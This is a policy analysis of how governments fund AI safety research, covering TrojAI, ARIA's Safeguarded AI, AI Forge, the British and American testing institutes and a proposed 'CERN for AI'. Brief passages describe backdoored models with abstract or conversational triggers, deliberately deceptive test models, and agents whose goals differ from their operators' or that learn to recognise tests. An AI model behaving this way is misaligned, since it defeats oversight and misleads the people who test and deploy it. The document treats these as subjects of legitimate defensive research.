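Areas of AI safety research differ greatly in maturity and in how much developers already spend on them. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed 39% as work on human feedback, which mainly concerns training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Another 24% were about interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. None were mainly about multi-agent safety, which deals with harm from interactions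 between AI systems.

Training on human feedback started as safety research, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, so companies had a reason to pay for it. It is now an established technique and a poor choice for an ARPA-type agency. Debate, in which two AI models criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, was in the same group of papers but much less developed. An agency therefore has to choose specific techniques within a research area.

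The table applies the three conditions to five lines of research. The targets are only examples, and the other entries are rough judgements based partly on what companies published up to 2024.

| Research line | Example of a target | Stage | Developers' reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | users prefer the new model's answers | established | strong, because products improve |
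| Detecting sabotaged models | few missed trojans and no false alarms | early for large models | moderate, because customers want models they can trust |
| Data centres secure against hostile states | expert attackers fail to steal a model | partly developed | weak unless a buyer demands it |
| Multi-agent safety | trading systems avoid a crash in simulated markets | early | weak, because blame is hard to assign |
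| Safety by design | a proof that a system stays below a stated level of risk | very early | weak, because current products gain little |

Market incentives for multi-agent safety are weak because, when several companies' systems cause harm together, it may be impossible to say which company should have prevented it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between automated trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects companies to fix visible failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that give bad customer service, but to leave gaps in multi-agent safety. Kraprayoon also thinks protecting AI models from hostile states may take years of research, which companies may fail to coordinate without a clear sign of demand.

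Safety by design means developing kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example because mathematicians can prove limits on their behaviour. It fits the early part of the S-curve, but it may be too early for a programme, because nobody knows whether it can work for very capable systems. A programme manager would have to start with a small system and increase its size in stages.

Developers may also keep the results of their safety research to themselves. Delaney and colleagues mention that publishing could help competitors or attackers, and that papers take time to write. Some results could also be legally awkward. Researchers sometimes build a deliberately deceptive model to test whether safety techniques can correct it, and a company that had done this might find it harder to claim in court that it did not know about the danger. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025)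 argues that companies have similar reasons not to study or publicise harm from products already on sale. It cites lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves. These are only allegations, and they reveal little about what research the company did, but the incentive is plausible.

A public agency can help with unpublished research even if companies spend a lot on it. For example, developers need safety tests to satisfy regulators but benefit from easy ones. An agency that paid independent researchers to design harder tests would duplicate some company work but still give the public something new.

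The count of papers is only a rough guide to where the gaps are. It leaves out unpublished work, and its search rules missed some relevant Google DeepMind research on multi-agent systems. It also stops in July 2024, so an agency would need a new survey before using these gaps to choose programmes.

### Access to models and computing power

An ARPA-type agency assumes it can pay outsiders to do the research. In AI safety, outsiders may lack access to what they need to study. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access for outside testers into access to the model itself, information about it and time to examine it. These are partly separate, since a team that can use every feature of a model for three days may learn less than one with basic access for three months.

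AI safety researchers need different resources for different questions. They can test whether a model gives dangerous advice by sending it questions, as any customer can. Interpretability researchers need the weights, though an older or smaller model may be good enough. A team that wants to know how training produces deception may have to train models itself, which takes far more computing power. Delaney and colleagues put the cost of the computation needed to train the leading models of 2024 at tens of millions of dollars. At that price, one training run could use up the entire budget of a $30 million programme like the one in Azoulay and colleagues' example.

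TrojAI shows how depending on public releases can delay research. OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in June 2020, but TrojAI's teams could begin work on such models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. That 32-month wait was nearly as long as a typical ARPA-E project. The programme also ended without covering models with more than seven billion weights, models trained to reason at length, or AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Its detectors may work on some of these systems, but the programme did not test that.

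Companies and public bodies now offer researchers free or discounted access, but their terms are often vague. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten such schemes, including six run by leading AI companies. Six of the ten gave no duration for the access. A manager would struggle to plan a three-year programme around access that might stop after six months.

Lavinda also found that winning an award doesn't guarantee being able to use it. She had won a 25-person account for her university research team, but the university required a review of even free AI tools. Eighteen days after she asked for permission, she had a ticket number but no decision. This is one case over a short period, and other universities may be faster. But an agency could avoid some of these delays by settling the terms with universities before a programme starts.

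A government agency has more bargaining power than a professor. Araujo and colleagues think that government status has probably helped AI safety institutes negotiate access, because companies know that stricter rules may follow if they refuse. Kraprayoon suggests offering companies something in return, such as shared rights to inventions and early use of the results. But an agency that relies on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings about its model, and one that relies on the threat of regulation may lose access when the government changes. The safest arrangement would be a contract that set the level and length of access and let the researchers publish after a limited delay for security fixes.

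### Three-year programmes and faster models

Researchers often measure AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a system can finish. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If this growth, which is at least threefold a year, continued for a three-year programme, the task length would grow at least 27-fold, to more than 13 hours.

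Progress could also be faster. If the length doubles every d months, a 36-month programme sees it grow by a factor of:

2^(36 ÷ d)

With a doubling time of four months, half an hour doubles nine times in three years, a factor of 512, and becomes 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. A manager who planned safeguards for a system that writes short pieces of code would finish them when the systems in use were very different.

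These sums are not forecasts. The half-hour figure covers some programming tasks and predates the newer models of 2026. Systems that do well on long tasks may still fail at simple ones, and longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow by 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, or speed up if AI systems help to improve AI. But even the slower of the two rates is a serious problem for a programme with a fixed technical plan.

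TrojAI had to adapt to this kind of change. It began when language models were much smaller, and many of its early rounds used image models with simple triggers. By the end, Reese and colleagues judged that large language models had made traditional detection methods obsolete. They reasoned that there are too many possible inputs, and that an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The programme survived partly because IARPA extended it in 2022 and kept adding new kinds of model. An ordinary grant for detecting trojans in image models might have met all its aims and been much less useful. Rapid change is therefore also an argument for the ARPA approach, which lets managers replace a method halfway through a programme.

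Some safety questions outlast any particular model. Reese and colleagues say that researchers still lack a good theory of why some trojans are harder to find than others. They also want to know whether detectors can work against trojans that attackers protect with cryptography. A mathematical answer to either question would apply to any future model that met its assumptions. By contrast, one TrojAI experiment found that signs of a trojan usually became clear by about the fourth of a language model's 32 layers, or successive stages of calculation. That finding is useful, but it might not hold for a model with a different design.

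Questions that stay relevant for years are often the hardest to turn into milestones. A manager can check every six months how many trojans a detector has found, but work on a theory may show little progress for years and then suddenly succeed. An agency that insisted on regular numerical progress would tend to choose work that goes out of date, while one that funded only theory would look more like an ordinary science funder.

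The agency could combine the two by fixing the test but letting the model change. It could require a team's method for finding trojans to work on the most capable model whose weights are available when the programme ends, rather than on one that exists when it starts. The programme manager would replace the test models every six months and reserve part of the computing budget for larger ones. Teams would then have a reason to look for methods that still work as models grow, and the manager could drop any method that worked only on the old models.

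## Where public AI safety research sits now, and proposals for a new body

Governments fund AI safety research mainly through programmes at broad research agencies and through dedicated institutes. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models. A Brussels think tank has proposed a European laboratory that would fund outside research and also build its own advanced models. A dedicated institute does not always have more money than a programme at a broad agency. The American institute receives about half as much each year as a single programme at Britain's ARIA.

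### Safeguarded AI at ARIA

That programme is Safeguarded AI. ARIA gave it £59 million to spend between mid-2024 and the end of 2027, about £17 million a year, or 8% of the agency's budget. Its first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, set out to show that a powerful AI system could do valuable work in risky settings under a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy such systems only through a "gatekeeper", a set of checks that blocks any design without an acceptable proof of safety.

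Suppose an AI system has to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, including random influences such as the wind. They then write a specification, for instance that the chance of a blackout must stay below one in a thousand. The AI designs the control software and produces a certificate, a piece of mathematics showing that the software meets the specification. A small program that people can inspect then checks the certificate. Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that finding a certificate may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

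One kind of certificate is a danger score, V, which the AI calculates for every possible state of the grid. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is never negative;
- V is at least 1 during a blackout;
- on average, V does not rise from one moment to the next.

It follows that:

chance of ever having a blackout ≤ V at the start

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and plays only fair or losing games. The gambler has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000, because a higher chance would make the games profitable on average. Likewise, a grid that starts with a score of 0.001 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout.

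However, the guarantee covers only the model. If the engineers forgot to include ice storms in the model, a valid certificate gives no protection against them. Ammann accepts that people will have to check the specifications and assumptions very carefully once AI does most of the proving, and part of the programme develops ways to help them do this.

Safeguarded AI has one theme but needs expertise from many fields. ARIA pays for mathematics that can describe very different systems in a common language, and for databases that let many AI agents work on proofs at once. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, six teams from subjects including economics, law and philosophy study how to connect the technology with society's values. Those values matter when, for example, somebody has to decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable.

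ARIA first looked for applications in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. A team led by the start-up HASH chose the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in that business, built mathematical models of their processes and is now developing products with industrial partners. Renaissance Philanthropy recommended this kind of early contact with users, but the team initiated it because ARIA had no health service or grid operator as a client.

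ARIA then changed the programme substantially. It had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for one team to adapt AI models to this kind of work from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended. But general-purpose models improved so fast that ARIA saw more value in better tools that any model could use, so it cancelled the work and moved the money to the tools.

The agency also gave up much of its original strategy. Ammann writes that countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA had also thought that companies might not release the riskiest models openly, which it now considers false. It cancelled the next call for applications in areas such as energy and chose cybersecurity as its first priority. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director.

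DARPA's HACMS programme is an encouraging precedent from cybersecurity. It used mathematical proofs to remove exploitable errors from software, and the proven parts held up when expert attackers tried to break into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who managed HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive. But the work of proving has tended to grow out of proportion to the size of the software. Ammann expects AI tools to change that, but lists how much they can help as an open question. In a call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA asked some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it. It has since reopened the call with quarterly reviews, but expects to fund only a few projects this way.

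The change of plan is a good example of active management. Under an ordinary grant, the machine-learning team would probably have spent its £18 million on a method ARIA no longer believed in. But the new plan also changed the programme's purpose. A gatekeeper would have restricted what powerful AI could do, whereas verified software mainly limits the damage hackers can do, with or without AI. ARIA was free to make this choice because its mission is open. A director whose agency existed only for AI safety would have had more reason to look for another way to control powerful AI.

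With about a year left, the programme's main products are still under development. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. That is reasonable for free tools, but it makes the programme hard to judge. A fairer early test would be whether a software company or a grid operator uses the tools in 2028 without ARIA paying for it.

### TrojAI and AI Forge

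IARPA's TrojAI programme had more obvious users, because intelligence agencies want to know whether somebody has sabotaged a model before they rely on it. Its detectors worked well on some kinds of trojan but not on others, so work remained when the programme ended. But IARPA had no duty to replace it, and its five newer AI programmes are mainly about extracting information.

DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, announced a newer American scheme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. Their partner is the US institute that tests AI models, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) and NSF's announcement describe the scheme as university-led research on interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working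 when somebody attacks it). The White House's AI Action Plan had asked DARPA to lead a programme on the same three subjects.

The agencies chose the problems together with the likely users. In January 2026 eight leading AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and they agreed on 15 research challenges. One is to work out why an AI agent failed after a long series of steps, without looking inside the model. Another is to build secure "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an agent can do even if its goals differ from its operator's. A third is to find tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use, since capable agents can learn to recognise a test.

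DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This is only partly convincing, since interpretability accounted for about a quarter of the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted at three leading companies. But military and intelligence agencies may need versions of the technology that ordinary customers don't need, such as an agent that can work with secret and public files without mixing them up. The case for public money is stronger for those versions than for interpretability in general.

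The scheme's terms are more modest than its ambitions. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects that cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, with several awards annually. Teams must share their results, preferably under an open-source licence. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, which excludes many AI researchers at American universities.

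DARPA received nearly 130 responses. The non-profit Riverside Research runs the competition, and the company GovSignals operates its website. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, each university may submit one proposal per cycle, a new cycle starts about every six months, and projects in the first cycle were limited to $1.5 million each. If all 129 universities on the site applied and five won, the success rate would be about 4%, half that of ARPA-E's competition for grid storage and its two sister programmes.

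AI Forge gives researchers access to computing and models that most universities cannot buy. Computing costs do not count toward the project limit, and applicants estimate how much computing time and how many model credits they need. In the first cycle, researchers used the models through the cloud and could not run them on their own machines. That is enough for testing how a model behaves, but it may not be enough for interpretability researchers, who need the weights.

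In AI Forge, unlike an ordinary DARPA programme, companies and government agencies agreed on the problems together, and a governing council chooses the winners after a "pitch day". DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, therefore seems to have less personal discretion than Joshua Elliott had. A council can draw on the knowledge of many users, but it may also pass over an unusual proposal that one enthusiastic manager would have backed. The challenges are questions, with no numerical target like the $100 one for grid storage. The last step is a demonstration to the council, and the published procedure does not mention independent testers like those who checked TrojAI's detectors.

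The short projects suit a fast-moving technology. DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a second set, with nine challenges in place of 15. The new list includes the control of AI systems that do research by themselves. It also has a fourth subject, AI assurance, which covers how to check scientific results that go beyond human expertise. These would have been much harder to add to a three-year programme with a fixed plan. But a year is too short for most theoretical work, such as establishing whether detectors can find trojans that attackers protect with cryptography.

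There are no results yet. On 26 August 2026 GovSignals listed no active projects, so a team that works for the full 12 months cannot finish before late August 2027.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. The government created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025, when it put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute's own staff test advanced models, often before their release, and have published Inspect, testing software that anyone can use.

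The institute also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project, announced in July 2025 with more than £15 million, offers grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Work on unreleased models is better done in-house, because a company may share such a model with a few dozen vetted officials but is unlikely to share it with every university that wins a grant. Grants suit research that does not need the newest model, such as mathematical work on whether one AI system can reliably check another, since the institute could not hire an expert in every relevant branch of mathematics.

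The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, began in a similar way. In November 2024, it and the British institute published a joint report on an Anthropic model that both had tested before release. The government has since renamed the American institute twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

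The American centre still has excellent access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The centre can also work in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. However, the companies take part voluntarily, and NIST describes any product improvements they make as voluntary too.

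The centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In Azoulay and colleagues' example, a programme costs $30 million and lasts about three years. One such programme would therefore use the centre's entire budget for about three years, leaving nothing for its own staff.

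Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. A company that shares an unreleased model wants to know who will see it and what will happen to the findings, and an acting director with another full-time job cannot easily give lasting assurances.

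The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could soften findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The same official might both increase the centre's budget and delay an awkward report.

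In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. On 24 November the centre did release a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra help that AI gives a person attempting a task. Good methods are useful to every tester, but a hospital choosing between two models learns more from the results on those models than from advice about how to test them.

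Congress may write the centre into law. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill to do so by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), gives the proposed budget as $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the current figure. That would make the centre slightly larger than its British counterpart.

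The bill began as part of a 269-page draft on AI policy. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. AI evidently crosses the committee boundaries that helped tie earlier ARPA-type agencies to one sector. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a December vote on a combined version, before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027.

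### CERN for AI

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a much larger body. They wrote the plan for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, after Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Using its name for the proposed body is a little misleading, because CERN studies nature without a practical user in mind, whereas the AI laboratory would be expected to produce systems that hospitals and manufacturers trust enough to use.

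The laboratory would work in four areas:

- basic research on making AI easier to understand and more reliable;
- turning promising methods into advanced AI systems;
- applications to major problems in society;
- hardware for responsible AI development.

At least 25% of the laboratory's resources would go to foundational work. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund universities and companies, as at DARPA, and the laboratory would also employ its own teams. Petropoulos and colleagues think in-house teams are essential for protecting sensitive work and combining new ideas quickly. The plan would thus bring the British institute's two kinds of research into one organisation, on a far larger scale.

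Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the first three years would cost €30 billion to €35 billion. That is at least €10 billion a year, more than twice DARPA's budget. The minimum for foundational work would be:

0.25 × €30 billion = €7.5 billion

This would pay for about a hundred programmes the size of Safeguarded AI. If each needed its own director, the laboratory would have to find as many as DARPA employs, all from in or near one subject, while competing with AI companies for the same people. A shortage of directors could therefore become the main limit on the research well before the laboratory had spent all its money.

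The main objection is that a laboratory building advanced systems would be doing what the leading AI companies do. A laboratory that spends billions on a model will want it to perform well, and its funders will compare the model with American and Chinese ones. Safety research could narrow to work that helps the next model launch on time. A successful laboratory would also be another competitor in a race that already leaves little time for testing.

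The plan's critics have some grounds for concern. Petropoulos and colleagues name economic advancement, security and trustworthy AI as three priorities for Europe, and much of their introduction is about Europe's lack of large technology companies. These three priorities would make it hard for a director to choose between a more capable model and a safer one. The 25% minimum is a real protection, but the laboratory could still spend up to three times as much on everything else.

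Petropoulos and colleagues reply that safety depends on how a system is built. They argue that making advanced AI reliable is still an unsolved scientific problem, and quote OpenAI's admission that its safety techniques at the time would not work for much more capable systems. If that is right, researchers have to try new designs at full scale, which they cannot do by sending questions to a finished product. They also propose two independent expert boards, one of which would check that the work fits the laboratory's mission, but member countries would keep final control.

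The reply is strong for research on safety by design and on how training produces deception, where scientists need to control the training. It is much weaker for detecting trojans or studying how several AI systems interact, because researchers can do a lot of that work on existing models. It also does not justify having the laboratory compete with companies to sell or license its systems. A smaller laboratory could train models only for experiments and would face less pressure to release them. The expert boards might help, but they could only give advice, and the governments receiving it may have joined mainly for economic reasons.

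### RAISE

The European Commission has started with a €107 million pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which it launched in November 2025 with money from the EU's research budget. That is about a third of 1% of the lower estimate for CERN for AI. RAISE links researchers, data and computing power across existing institutions to improve AI itself, including its safety, and to help scientists in other subjects use AI.

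Critics complain that RAISE lacks focus. It has many fields and users, and no single outcome by which to rank its projects. A grant to make language models more honest would compete with one to design new materials, and reviewers would have no common measure for comparing them. Its budget would cover only about four programmes of the size in Azoulay and colleagues' example, which is enough to matter in one or two fields but not across European science.

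Its breadth is easier to defend if its main purpose is to spread the use of AI. A chemist and a climate scientist may need the same computers and similar training, and Paschkewitz and Patt would probably approve of a scheme that provides them. That defence is weaker for AI safety, because safety would be one subject among many, with no budget of its own that a director had to protect.

### What each placement gains and loses

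The table compares the main schemes as they stood in late 2026. The British budget is approximate because it comes from the Associated Press's comparison with the American budget. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Scheme | Money | Main users | Fields | Access to models | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million over 3½ years | makers of critical software | mathematics, computing, social science | models on the market | tools in development |
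| TrojAI | – | intelligence agencies | machine learning, security | models with public weights | tested detectors |
| AI Forge | up to $1.5 million a project at first | defence and intelligence agencies, AI companies | machine learning, security | advanced models through the cloud | none by August |
| UK institute | about $80 million a year | government, developers | several, partly through grants | models before release | published tests, free software |
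| US centre | $10 million a year | government, developers | AI testing, security | models before release, some without safeguards | over 40 evaluations, many unpublished |
| CERN for AI (proposed) | €30–35 billion over 3 years | European companies and public services | AI, hardware, applications | its own models | none |

Broad agencies can bring in distant fields most easily. ARIA could adopt methods that DARPA had tested on helicopters, and its chief executive already knew those methods well. The British institute can bring in other fields through grants, but the American centre can hardly do so on its present budget. But an agency does not have to be broad to do this. A dedicated funder with $100 million a year could also hire a mathematician and an economist, provided its leaders did not define AI safety as a branch of machine learning.

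The main weakness of a programme inside a broad agency is that the agency can stop giving AI safety priority. IARPA's TrojAI has ended and ARIA's Safeguarded AI is due to end in 2027, and neither agency has to start another programme on the subject. A dedicated institute keeps people working on AI year after year, which matters because testers get better with practice, but its government can still change its purpose. The British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names, and the American one now also has to promote innovation. Defining an institute's mission in law would protect it more than putting it in the name.

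An AI safety body needs independence from both ministers and AI companies, and the existing schemes tend to have one without the other. ARIA's staff choose projects without ministers' approval and can do much of their work with models that anyone can buy. The two institutes have access to models that few outsiders see, but they depend on the companies' cooperation and on the government of the day. AI Forge lets companies help guide research that might expose faults in their own products. A CERN for AI would not need the companies' models, but it would become a developer itself, so somebody else would have to test its work.

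The institutes are closest to the people who can act on a finding. If a tester discovers before release that a model will help someone break into a bank, the developer can fix it within weeks. A new method from a university takes longer to be adopted, because an engineer at a company has to notice it, adapt it and accept any extra cost. AI Forge tries to speed this up by involving companies from the start. The defence agencies behind it could do more by refusing to buy models that fail tests that come out of the research. That would give AI safety the kind of customer that Mowery thought energy lacked.

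Laws can also create demand for safety research. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills that came out of Obernolte's draft, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. Those reviewers would need better tests, so they would be natural users of work like TrojAI's. Congress had not held a hearing on the bill by mid-September 2026.

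A government can also place the work in more than one body, as AI Forge does by pairing DARPA and NSF with the American testing centre. The agencies can pay for new methods, and the centre can try them on models that universities are not allowed to see. But the centre needs enough staff to run those trials and enough freedom to publish failures, and in November 2026 it was short of money and had no permanent director.
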